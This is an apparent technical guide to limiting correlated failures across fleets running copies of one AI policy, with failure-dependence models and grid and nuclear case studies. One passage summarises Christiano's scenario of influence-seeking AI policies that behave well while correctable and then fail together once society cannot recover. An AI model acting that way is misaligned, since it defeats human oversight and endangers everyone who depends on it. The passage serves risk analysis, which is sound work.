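Each entry on the list should include the trigger, its reach (how many copies could meet it in one period) and how the policy responds. The reach should be a number or a range, because a shared scenario can involve seven cars at a set of roadworks or 829 in a blackout. Engineers can estimate it from the fleet's own location records. For a power cut, for example, they can count how many vans were inside each supply district at different times of day.

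Engineers then need to ask what happens if all those copies respond in the same way. In a power cut, the vans send requests to the remote staff. If the staff fall behind, the vans stand at junctions, which adds work for recovery crews and the emergency hotline, and the crews have to drive through streets that the vans have blocked. Engineers can stop following the chain when the next response no longer depends on anything the vans share. They should also check whether the original trigger affects the support directly. In San Francisco, Waymo's own facilities also lost power, so the company began calling cars back to its depots at about 3 p.m., two hours before the requests piled up.

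It also helps to search in the opposite direction, starting from each thing the copies depend on and asking what would happen if it stopped, slowed down or supplied wrong information. Each of these failures is a separate entry. If a map server stops, every van may park, but if it supplies an outdated map, the vans may all drive down a closed road with no sign of a fault.

The list needs revising after every repair, since a repair can create a new common input or setting. After the blackout, Waymo built a system that marks a whole region as being without power, to give cars more context and reduce their requests to remote staff. If someone marks the wrong region, every car there receives the same false information. NHTSA (2026) describes the interim remedy for the flooding defect as new maps and tighter weather limits for all the affected cars, and an error in either would have reached all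 of them. The software update for construction zones went to every driverless Waymo within two weeks. A release with a new defect could spread through the fleet just as fast, unless the operator staged it.

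## Choose which joint outcome to limit

Once engineers know which scenarios many copies encounter, someone has to decide which joint outcome the fleet limit should cover. That choice determines whether dependence between copies counts as a danger, because failing together makes a fleet look better on some measures and much worse on others.

### Five measures of joint failure

Let K be the number of the N copies that fail in a period, and let L(K) be the resulting loss, measured in money, injuries or some other unit. Most fleet limits can use one of five measures.

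| Measure | Where it fits | Value if all copies fail together, compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| P(K ≥ 1), the probability of any failure | A single failure is already a disaster | Lower |
| P(K ≥ k), the probability of at least k failures | Someone can deal with fewer than k failures at once, but not with k | Higher, if k is well above the average number of failures |
| P(K = N), the probability of total failure | One working copy is enough | Higher |
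| E[L(K)], the expected loss | Good periods can pay for bad ones | Higher, if each further failure costs more than the last |
| CVaR, the average loss in the worst share α of periods | The size of the worst losses matters most | Higher, if losses grow at least in proportion to K |

P(K ≥ 1) is easy to misuse because it ignores how many vans fail. Suppose each of the 1,000 vans fails on one day in 1,000, and the operator must keep the probability of any failure below 1% per day. If the vans fail independently, that probability is about 63%. If they always fail on the same day, it is only 0.1%. The operator could therefore meet the limit by making the vans fail together, which makes sense only if a thousand crashes are no worse than one.

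P(K = N), the probability that all N fail, suits backup systems. One example is defence in depth, in which AI developers stack several protections so that safety survives if some of them fail (Dung and Mai, 2025). The measure is nearly useless for a fleet of 1,000 delivery vans, because it would not count a day on which 999 of them crash.

P(K ≥ k) suits most fleets better, but it counts k failures the same as N failures. A second threshold partly fixes this. For example, an operator could allow ten or more failures on one day in 10,000, and a hundred or more on one day in a million.

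The shape of L determines how dependence between failures affects the expected loss. If every failure adds the same loss, dependence makes no difference. If the loss is K², so that each further failure adds more than the last, the expected daily loss is about 2 for the independent vans and 1,000 for the vans that fail together. Dependence can also lower the expected loss. If a recovery firm charges a flat fee for each day it is called out, however many vans it collects, the operator of the independent fleet pays on about 630 days in 1,000, while the operator of the other fleet pays on one.

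CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is an average over the worst outcomes only:

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

where q(u) is the smallest loss that the fleet exceeds with probability no more than u. If the loss is simply K, the worst 1 per cent of days average 4.4 failures in the independent fleet and 100 in the fleet that fails together. The figure is 100 and not 1,000 because only a tenth of those worst days have any failures. For the worst 0.1 per cent of days, the averages are 5.7 and 1,000. If α is much larger than the probability of the shared scenario, ordinary days dilute the disaster.

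### What assuming independence can cost

Engineers often know how likely each copy is to fail but not how the failures depend on one another. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, work out how much they risk by assuming independence. They define the correlation gap as

κ = (expected cost under the worst joint distribution) / (expected cost under independence)

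where both distributions give each copy the same failure probability. If κ is close to 1, it isn't worth spending much to learn about dependence.

The gap is small when the cost function is submodular, meaning that a further failure adds no more when many copies have already failed than when few have. If the cost also never falls as failures increase, κ is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The probability of any failure meets both conditions, because the first failure adds 1 and later ones add nothing. The vans almost reach this bound. In the worst distribution, exactly one van fails each day, so the probability of a failure is 1, compared with 0.63 under independence. The vans in this distribution never fail together, as they would in a common-mode failure.

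Costs are supermodular when each further failure adds at least as much cost as it would have if fewer copies had failed. For such costs, Agrawal and colleagues prove that the worst distribution makes copies fail together as often as their individual failure probabilities allow. If those probabilities are equal, either every copy fails or none does. The gap can then grow exponentially with the number of copies.

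In their example, a supplier has 20 customers, each of whom needs one unit with probability 1/2. The supplier can buy 19 units in advance for 19, or 20 units for 22, and each unit it is short costs 2²⁰, or about a million. If the customers' needs are independent, all 20 need a unit with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the expected cost of being one short is 1. Buying 19 units then has an expected total cost of 20, which is 2 less than buying 20 units. But if the supplier assumes independence when the customers in fact either all need a unit or all don't, buying 19 units has an expected cost of more than 524,000, while buying 20 would still cost 22.

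P(K ≥ k) belongs to neither class when k is between 2 and N − 1. Only the kth failure changes whether the threshold is met, so the effect of each additional failure rises and then falls. Neither independence nor complete dependence is therefore the worst case. If exactly ten vans fail on one day in ten, and each van is equally likely to be among them, each still fails on one day in 1,000. The probability of ten or more failures is then 0.1, which is 100 times as high as when the whole fleet fails together and over 900,000 times as high as under independence. Engineers who check only those two extremes would underestimate how likely ten or more failures can be.

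### Data centres that disconnected together

Two incidents in Virginia show how a joint measure can reveal a problem that exists at no single site. They involved simple protective controllers instead of AI, but the controllers resembled copies of a policy because those at many sites followed similar rules and received the same input, the grid's voltage.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated the first incident. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), a surge-protection device on a high-voltage line failed at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. Automatic equipment tried several times to switch the line back on, resulting in six faults in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared each fault correctly within 66 milliseconds, but during the faults the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

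Data centres have batteries to carry them through such dips, and many return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some switch to backup power after three disturbances within a minute and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres that disconnected without any action by the grid's own equipment.

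A sudden loss of demand leaves too much generation running, so frequency and voltage rise. In 2024 the rise was small and operators corrected it. The second incident, on 22 July 2026, was larger. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states, a single line failed at 7.56 a.m. and data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM initially gave the total as about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of these two losses. It brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30.

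The sites had little reason to see a problem. Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that each transfer to backup power was a success for the building and that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to batteries costs a site almost nothing, while losing power to its computers is very expensive, so designers chose cautious settings and then copied the designs from campus to campus. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu, by contrast, holds that the sites are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Both can be right if Savalia is judging the settings by the site's needs and Bernabeu by the grid's.

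It follows that K has to count the right thing. If K is the number of sites that lost power to their computers, it may have been zero on both days, and any limit on it would have been met. The grid is affected by the demand that disappears, which is

X = Σ wᵢDᵢ

where wᵢ is the demand of site i, and Dᵢ is 1 if the site disconnects and 0 if it stays. A useful limit would cap P(X ≥ x) for some number of megawatts x. For the vans, the equivalent is to count every van that blocks a junction, including those that stopped as a precaution and broke no safety requirement of their own.

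PJM (2026), which now puts the July loss at nearly 3,900 MW, proposed a rule on 16 November that would require each computing site of 50 MW or more to stay connected through such disturbances. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent the federal regulator a separate proposal the same month. A rule for each site is sensible here because it removes the shared response, but it does not limit X. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of these large sites and forecasts additions of up to 30,000 MW by 2030, so if the rule fails to cover some kind of disturbance, far more demand could be lost than would be today.

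### Set k where recovery capacity ends

Grid operators also provide a model for choosing the threshold. ERCOT, which operates the separate and smaller Texas grid, has calculated that losing more than 3,200 MW of demand at once would endanger its frequency. It based that number on what the grid can absorb, not on how reliable the data centres are. PJM recovered from a larger loss in July, so a loss that would endanger one grid can be manageable on another.

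ERCOT compared this threshold with groups of large sites that might disconnect together. It found four groups that could exceed 3,200 MW if they used all the power it has approved for them. No group exceeds that level yet, but ERCOT may restrict operations if one is about to. Keeping a group's total demand below the threshold is a very strong joint limit. Even if every site in the group disconnects, the grid can absorb the loss, so the limit works without knowing how the failures depend on one another.

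For a fleet of vans, k is the smallest number of simultaneous failures that the people and equipment dealing with them cannot handle in time. Suppose the operator has 12 recovery crews, each crew needs 40 minutes per van, and the city needs its junctions clear within two hours. The crews can remove 36 vans, so k is 37. But if a power cut also leaves half the crews unable to get through the traffic, the rest can remove only 18 vans, and k falls to 19. The operator should do the same calculation for the emergency hotline, the remote staff and anything else that each failure uses, then use the lowest result as k.

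The calculation should assume the conditions in which the failures are likely to happen. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, the fire department was so busy that a k based on its normal spare capacity would have been too high.

Initial failures can also cause secondary ones. The second wave in Virginia was 37 per cent as large as the first. If stalled vans trapped others at that rate, 14 initial failures would become about 19 and exhaust the crews. So either K has to include secondary failures, or the threshold for initial failures has to be 14.

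The complete fleet limit is then P(K ≥ k) ≤ δ, where δ, chosen separately from ε, is the highest acceptable probability of the joint outcome in one period. If δ is 1 in 100,000 per day, a fleet at this limit would overwhelm its crews about once every 270 years on average.

Engineers can limit the worst result on their list of scenarios even when nobody can estimate probabilities. ERCOT's *Large Load Stability Studies Whitepaper* (2025) specifies that studies for connecting a large site should record the maximum loss of demand across all the events studied. The studies should also treat other nearby electronic loads as easily disconnected unless there is evidence that they can stay on. This is a sensible default for AI fleets too, although the recorded maximum can miss worse outcomes from events that weren't studied.

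### A failure from which society could not recover

When 19 vans block the junctions, they disrupt the city for an evening. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay on how AI could go catastrophically wrong, considers a threshold for society as a whole. Companies, police forces and armies hand more and more work to AI systems, until society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure". A local shock then makes a few systems fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance and push other systems further from the conditions of their training, so more of them fail.

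Christiano also gives a reason to expect the failure when people can no longer recover from it. Training keeps policies that score well, and a policy that seeks influence for itself would score well because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Such a policy has a reason to behave as intended while people can still correct it. Once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure, every such policy would lose that reason at about the same time. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce these policies, but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

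If this is right, the probability of joint failure would jump when society crossed the threshold, so years of good behaviour beforehand would be weak evidence about what came next. One objection is that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a general collapse, and so might restrain the others. But even without hidden motives, brittle systems could fail together under unfamiliar conditions, and recovery could be difficult because there may no longer be enough people able to do the work by hand.

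The value of k should fall as people come to depend more on automation, even if the fleet stays the same size. It should also reflect the worst circumstances, not average ones, because Christiano expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to begin during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when recovery would first become impossible.

An outcome that nobody can recover from also needs a limit on its probability over a period much longer than a day. A probability of 1 in a million per day comes to about 3.6 per cent over a century. Expected loss is a poor measure for such an outcome, because no good years would follow to make up for it.

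Christiano warns that if people deal efficiently with small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before the catastrophe. The data centres did have medium-sized failures first, with losses of about 1,500 MW in July 2024 and again in February 2025, and NERC published advice after the first. But there was still no enforceable national standard when a much larger loss followed in July 2026, and PJM proposed its own requirements only after that loss.

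### One reactor, one site, one incident

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide whether to limit risk for each reactor or for a group of reactors together. A common benchmark in the United States is a core damage probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A limit on each reactor doesn't address joint outcomes like the one at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, when one tsunami led to meltdowns in three of the site's six reactors.

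A limit for the site is not automatically better. Take six reactors that each exactly meet the benchmark:

| Yearly probability at a site with six reactors | Reactors fail independently | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage in at least one | about 6 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Core damage in at least two | about 1 in 7 million | 1 in 10,000 |

If the site limit were 1 in 10,000 for any core damage, the independent reactors would each have to become about six times safer. The reactors that always fail together would already comply, even though an accident there would release far more radiation. A site limit should therefore cover either the size of the release or the number of damaged reactors.

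Laws on AI have started to define catastrophe by total harm, which resembles a threshold on L. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers risks that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's text, which requires the harm to arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model". The law doesn't define "incident", so it is unclear whether a thousand copies failing together would count as a single incident.

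The wording gives some support to counting the failures as one incident, because all the copies are the same model, and failures within an hour from one trigger fit the ordinary meaning of a single incident. But if each of a thousand copies seriously injured one person in a different town, a developer could argue that there were a thousand incidents, each far below the threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a broader definition in an earlier version of the bill, which covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though with a threshold of more than 100 people. A court might infer from the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" that the law excludes a series of similar harms spread over months, although legislators could have had other reasons to remove those words.

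Many common-mode failures would fall outside SB 53's definition however one counts them. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A fleet that crashed because it misjudged dark junctions would probably meet none of these conditions. SB 53 also has no equivalent of δ, because it doesn't cap the probability of a catastrophe. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

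A fleet limit can avoid the argument over what counts as one incident by adding up all the harm that copies of one policy do in a fixed period, whatever the cause. The threshold then has to be high enough that ordinary accidents alone rarely cross it. In a fleet of 100,000 independent vans, about 100 fail on an average day, so a threshold of 50 failures would be crossed almost daily without any shared cause. A threshold of 150 would be five standard deviations above the average, so independent failures would almost never reach it.

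## Model the dependence and calculate the chance of many failures

To check a fleet limit such as P(K ≥ k) ≤ δ, engineers need each van's failure probability and a model of how the failures depend on one another. Research on software for uses such as flight control provides a good model.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Their model allows some inputs to be harder than others, so independently written programs can still fail on the same inputs. The same algebra applies to a fleet if shared scenarios replace inputs.

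### Draw the scenario, then let each copy fail

The model generates each day's failures in two steps. First, a shared scenario s, such as "power cut" or "ordinary day", occurs with probability P(s). Then, given s, each copy fails independently of the others with probability θ(s), called the conditional failure probability.

Once s is known, the number of failures K follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over the scenarios gives

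P(K = k) = Σₛ P(s) · C(N, k) · θ(s)^k · (1 − θ(s))^(N−k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. To check a fleet limit, add up these probabilities from k to N.

Suppose a power cut occurs on one day in 1,000, and each of the 1,000 vans then fails with probability 0.5, depending on whether it meets a dark junction. On all other days each van fails with probability 0.0005. The average failure probability p = E[θ] is about 1 in 1,000, which just meets the limit for a single van. Ten or more failures almost never happen on an ordinary day, but they are practically certain in a power cut, when about 500 vans fail. P(K ≥ 10) is therefore about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 million if all the failures were independent.

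The model also gives the probability that two particular vans both fail. Given s it is θ(s)², so over all days it is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The p² is what independence would give, and the variance of θ is the excess. To turn this into a correlation, let each van's failure indicator be 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of two indicators is E[θ²] − p², which is Var(θ), and each indicator has variance p(1 − p). Hence

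ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)).

In the example E[θ²] is about 0.00025, or 250 times p², and ρ is about 0.25.

When failures are rare, the pairwise correlation ρ is approximately the probability that, if one van fails, another given van fails the same day. The exact probability is E[θ²]/p, which equals p + (1 − p)ρ. With p at 1 in 1,000 and ρ at 0.25, it is about one in four.

### Failures are independent only if θ never changes

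Eckhardt and Lee prove that copies fail independently if and only if θ(s) is the same in every scenario, apart from scenarios with total probability zero. For two copies, independence requires E[θ²] = p², which means Var(θ) = 0, so θ is constant. Conversely, if θ is constant, the mixture is a single binomial distribution.

The copies' failures can be dependent overall even though the model makes them independent once s is known. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with two coins. Under one condition each coin gives tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin gives tails half the time. But both give tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. If one coin lands on tails, the second condition is more likely, and so the other coin is more likely to land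 on tails too. Similarly, one van's failure is evidence that today is a bad day, and so that other vans are more likely to fail.

A low failure probability doesn't make failures independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures in any program, and even the hardest inputs make only 10 per cent of programs fail. The average failure probability is 2 in 10,000, and the pairwise correlation is only about 0.03. Yet a majority vote among five programs fails more than 20,000 times as often as the independence formula predicts. Getting the failure probability below 1 in a billion takes 17 programs, while the formula predicts five. Eckhardt and Lee invented these figures because they had almost no data on real programs, so the example shows that the result is sensitive to a small correlation but doesn't tell us how large the error is in practice.

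### What θ means for identical copies

Eckhardt and Lee's θ applies to a population of different programs that receive the same input. In a fleet, every copy runs the same policy but faces different private circumstances, so θ(s) is the share of those circumstances in which the policy fails, given the shared scenario s.

If there are no private differences, θ can take only two values. Suppose the policy is deterministic and every van receives exactly the same input, say an instruction from a faulty map server. Then either all the vans fail or none does, so θ(s) is always 0 or 1. In that case θ² = θ, which makes E[θ²] equal to p, and

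ρ = (p − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = 1.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through an example with four possible programs and five possible demands. A program picked at random fails with probability 0.0058. Two programs picked independently both fail with probability 0.0037, more than 100 times the probability if their failures were independent. But if an engineer picks one program at random and installs it twice, both copies fail with probability 0.0058, the same as a single copy.

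Real copies rarely receive identical inputs. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pair survived 82 per cent of failures caused by software, because many faults appeared only in particular machine states and the two machines were seldom in the same state. They also describe an experiment in which researchers gave a program a slightly altered version of an input that had made it fail. The chance that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault. So for identical copies θ(s) can take almost any value from 0 to 1, and engineers have to work it out for each scenario. θ(s) can also fall between 0 and 1 because each copy makes its own random choices.

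The description of s has to include everything the copies share that affects whether they fail. Suppose engineers record "power cut" but not whether the roads were icy. Most vans fail on icy power-cut days and few fail on the others, so the vans still tend to fail together within the recorded scenario, and the binomial step is wrong. Splitting the scenario into "power cut with ice" and "power cut without ice" fixes this. If learning that one van had failed would still change the estimate of another's chance of failing once s is known, s is missing something shared.

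Vans in different districts may also have different failure probabilities in the same scenario. *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (Frey and McNeil, 2003) handles this for borrowers by sorting them into groups, each with its own conditional probability of default. Engineers can similarly group vans by district, use a separate binomial for each district, and add the failures together before averaging over s.

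### Two policies instead of one

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to programs developed by different methods. Let θ_A(s) and θ_B(s) be the conditional failure probabilities of policies developed by methods A and B. The probability that a copy of A and a copy of B both fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

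Unlike a variance, the covariance between A and B can be negative. If A does badly in the scenarios where B does well, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Even when the covariance is positive, the chance that both members of a mixed pair fail is at most the average of the chances for an AA pair and a BB pair. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so θ_A θ_B is at most (θ_A² + θ_B²)/2.

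A negative covariance is hard to predict. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from one experiment and a negative correlation from another. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and in 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

Testing can also create dependence between programs that different teams wrote. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, point out that programs fail independently on a given input only if nothing links their development. Using the same randomly chosen set of tests on both programs generally removes this independence. When the tests miss a difficult input, both programs keep their faults there, so the probability that both fail on it rises by the variance in failure probability that the choice of tests introduces. Two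 AI policies are in a similar position if they passed the same safety evaluation and their developers fixed whatever problems it revealed.

Using two policies can also make a fleet limit harder to meet. Suppose policy A fails only in power cuts and policy B only in sudden ice. Each event happens on one day in 1,000, never on the same day, and makes every van with the vulnerable policy fail. If all 1,000 vans run policy A, the whole fleet fails on one day in 1,000. If half run each policy, 500 vans fail on each of two days in 1,000. The covariance between A and B is as low as it can be, and the average correlation across the fleet has fallen by about half. But if recovery crews can clear only 36 vans, they are overwhelmed on twice as many days. The same is true for any capacity below 500 vans, while crews who can clear between 500 and 999 are no longer overwhelmed at all.

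### A larger fleet doesn't thin the tail

The variance of K shows how even a small correlation adds up. K is the sum of N failure indicators, each with variance p(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρp(1 − p). Adding these gives

Var(K) = N p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the variance factor, by which dependence multiplies the variance. *Severe Loss Probabilities in Portfolio Credit Risk Models* (Babbs and Johnson, 1999) uses the same formula for the number of loans that default. For N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, the factor is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The share of the fleet that fails therefore varies from day to day as much as it would in a fleet of about 91 independent copies (1,000/11).

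Adding vans hardly raises that figure. With ρ at 0.01, a fleet of 100,000 vans averages out only as well as 99.9 independent copies would, and no fleet can exceed 1/ρ, which is 100. In the power-cut example, where ρ is about 0.25, the limit is four.

This equivalence holds only for the variance. In a fleet of 91 independent vans with p at 1 in 1,000, the probability that at least a tenth fail on the same day is about 6 in a billion billion. But a fleet of 1,000 with ρ = 0.01 could have a shared scenario that makes every van fail on one day in 100,000, so treating it as 91 independent vans would give a far too low probability of many failures.

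The tail of a large fleet depends on θ itself. Given s, the share of vans that fail has mean θ(s) and standard deviation √(θ(s)(1 − θ(s))/N), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. The failed fraction K/N therefore tends to θ(s), and for almost any fraction x

P(K/N ≥ x) → P(θ(s) ≥ x).

In a power cut, the fleet of 1,000 vans would have 500 failures, give or take about 16, and a fleet of 100,000 would have 50,000, give or take about 160. More vans make the share that fails in a power cut more predictable, but the probability that at least 40 per cent of the fleet fails remains 1 in 1,000. Similarly, Frey and McNeil prove that in a large loan portfolio exposed to one shared factor, the loss at any given percentile grows in proportion to the number of loans.

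If the fleet grows while recovery capacity stays fixed, failures are more likely to exceed that capacity. A mild shared scenario with θ(s) = 0.01 stops about 10 vans in a fleet of 1,000, which the crews can clear. In a fleet of 10,000, the same scenario stops about 100. An operator who adds vans without adding crews therefore has to recalculate P(K ≥ k), even if the policy and the scenarios haven't changed.

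### Three models of θ

Engineers who know P(s) and θ(s) for every scenario can put them into the mixture formula. Often they don't know these values, so they choose a standard two-parameter distribution for θ and set its parameters to match p and ρ. Three such models are widely used.

The beta-factor model comes from nuclear reliability. A fixed share β of each unit's failures comes from a common cause that hits every unit, and the remaining failures are independent. In terms of θ, this means

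θ = 1 with probability βp, and θ ≈ (1 − β)p otherwise.

For rare failures, ρ is almost exactly β. The model fits a shared defect that every copy will trigger, and an audit of accepted failures can supply β directly. In the earlier audit of the vans, β is 0.6 if the shared scenarios reach every van. According to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software, this model leaves out failures that affect more than one unit but not the whole group. It therefore can't represent a power cut that stops half the vans.

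The handbook of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also covers more detailed alternatives, such as the alpha-factor model, which gives a separate probability to exactly two units failing, exactly three, and so on. That is manageable for four pumps, but a fleet of 1,000 vans would need about 1,000 probabilities, nearly all of them for events that nobody has seen.

A beta distribution (unrelated to the beta factor despite its name) lets θ take any value between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), where

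a = p(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1).

K then has a beta-binomial distribution. *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software* (Nicola and Goyal, 1990) proposed this distribution for programs that fail together. It is easy to calculate and allows for bad days of every severity. But the curve isn't derived from a physical mechanism, so there is no particular reason to trust it for days much worse than any on record.

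The one-factor Gaussian copula comes from credit risk, and it does have a mechanism. Each borrower, or each van, has a hidden score

Yᵢ = √r · Z + √(1 − r) · eᵢ

where Z is a shared factor, eᵢ is private to van i, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. The van fails if its score falls below a threshold w, set so that this happens with probability p. Given Z, the conditional failure probability is

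θ(Z) = Φ( (w − √r · Z) / √(1 − r) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. One can think of Z as the day's driving conditions and of failure as what happens when conditions and bad luck together push a van past its limit.

The correlation between the hidden scores, r, is different from the correlation between the failures, ρ, and confusing the two leads to large errors. For example, when p is 1 in 1,000, r has to be about 0.61 to get ρ = 0.1.

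*Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (2024) notes that the Gaussian copula can't reflect tail dependence, the tendency of extreme outcomes to keep happening together however extreme they become. With r fixed at 0.61 and p at 1 in 1,000, a van has about a 10 per cent chance of failing if a particular other van has failed. If p falls to 1 in a million, that chance drops to about 1.5 per cent. If engineers estimate r from frequent minor incidents and then use it for rare, serious ones, the model will treat the serious failures as nearly independent, whether or not they are.

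### The same correlation with very different tails

Suppose we apply each model to a fleet of 1,000 vans, with p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1. All three then give the same average number of failures and the same variance. The table shows how many days in 10,000 would have at least a given number of failures.

| Days in 10,000 with | Beta-factor model (θ jumps to 1) | Gaussian copula | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
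| At least 1 failure | about 5,900 | about 950 | about 420 |
| At least 10 failures | about 1 | about 190 | about 180 |
| At least 100 failures | about 1 | about 17 | about 24 |
| At least 500 failures | about 1 | about 0.4 | about 0.04 |

The probability that at least 500 vans fail is about 1 in 10,000 in the beta-factor model, 4 in 100,000 under the Gaussian copula and 4 in a million under a beta distribution, a 25-fold range for the same p and ρ. At a threshold of ten failures the order is reversed, and the beta-factor model gives the lowest probability by a factor of about 180. So none of these models is the cautious choice for every threshold. An engineer who picks the beta-factor model because "everything fails at once" sounds pessimistic would badly underestimate how often 12 recovery crews face a heavy workload.

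At least 500 failures can be even more likely than under the beta-factor model. If θ jumps to 0.55 instead of 1, the shared scenario can happen about three times as often without changing p or ρ, and the probability of at least 500 failures rises to about 3.3 in 10,000.

The parameters p and ρ determine only the first two moments of θ, E[θ] and E[θ²]. Frey and McNeil show that the probability that k given copies all fail is E[θ^k], so the chance of large joint failures also depends on higher moments. Estimating those moments requires records of days when many copies failed, and a fleet that is safe enough to operate will have few of them.

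Babbs and Johnson measured how much the probability of many defaults can vary when the default probability and pairwise correlation are fixed. They used 1,000 loans that each default with probability 5 per cent and have a pairwise correlation of 7.66 per cent. Three models that banks used gave probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.11 per cent for at least 500 defaults. Other distributions of θ with the same two inputs give up to 1.5 per cent. The banks' models agreed fairly well because they assumed similarly smooth distributions.

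A fleet limit with δ at 1 in 100,000 concerns the 99.999th percentile, where the choice of distribution for θ can matter even when p and ρ are known. Frey and McNeil compared four distributions with the same p and ρ and found that the tails separated only beyond about the 99th percentile. They therefore judged the choice to be of minor practical importance once p and ρ are known, which may be reasonable for someone interested in losses on the worst day in 100. All four distributions were also smooth, while the θ of an AI policy with one serious blind spot may well jump.

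It is therefore better to build θ from the list of shared scenarios where possible, and to use a standard distribution only for the rest. Engineers should also calculate P(K ≥ k) with several distributions that give the same p and ρ. If some results are below δ and others above it, p and ρ aren't enough to decide whether the fleet meets its limit.

### When one failure causes the next

All of these models assume that copies fail independently once s is known. This is false if one copy's failure makes another's more likely, as happened when the first data centres to disconnect in Virginia raised the voltage and set off a second wave of disconnections. Adding external scenarios cannot correct the model in that case, because the earlier failures cause the later ones.

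Suppose a shared scenario has θ(s) = 0.01, so about ten vans stall at first. Each stalled or trapped van then traps another half a van on average, so the expected total is 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20. A model without trapping, adjusted to θ(s) = 0.02, gives the same average but too little variation, because it leaves out the way a few extra failures early on lead to more later. If the number of vans that each one traps follows a Poisson distribution, the total has a standard deviation of about 9, compared with about 4.5 in the adjusted model. If crews can clear 36 vans, the probability that they are overwhelmed in this scenario is about 5 per cent, but only about 0.04 per cent under the adjusted model.

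Failures can also make later failures less likely, for example if the operator suspends the service after the third crash. A mixture in which every copy has the same θ(s) can't represent this either, because Var(θ), and therefore ρ, is never negative.

The mixture formula is still useful for the initial failures. Engineers can draw a scenario, draw the number of copies that fail directly, and then simulate how those failures affect the streets, the remote staff and the other vans. K is the total number of failures at the end of the simulation. The share of simulated days on which K reaches k estimates the probability capped by the fleet limit. Checking a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes millions of simulated days, unless the engineers oversample the rare scenarios and weight the results to correct for it.

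## Estimate the dependence from tests and operation

The mixture formula needs P(s), how often each shared scenario occurs, and θ(s), how likely a copy is to fail in that scenario. A large fleet produces evidence about θ(s) quickly, but evidence about P(s) builds up day by day, and adding vans doesn't speed it up.

### Count days, not van-days

Suppose an operator wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that a shared failure has a probability below 1 in 1,000 per day. If the true probability were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such failure in n days would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls to 0.05 at

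n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995,

so the operator needs about 3,000 failure-free days, or more than eight years. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4,700 days.

A fleet of 1,000 vans collects 3,000 van-days in three days. If failures come only from private scenarios, those three days provide as much evidence as eight years with one van. But for an event that hits every van at once, the operator has observed only three days. Three days without such an event are compatible with a daily probability as high as 63 per cent, because an event with that probability still has about a 5 per cent chance (0.37³) of not occurring in three days.

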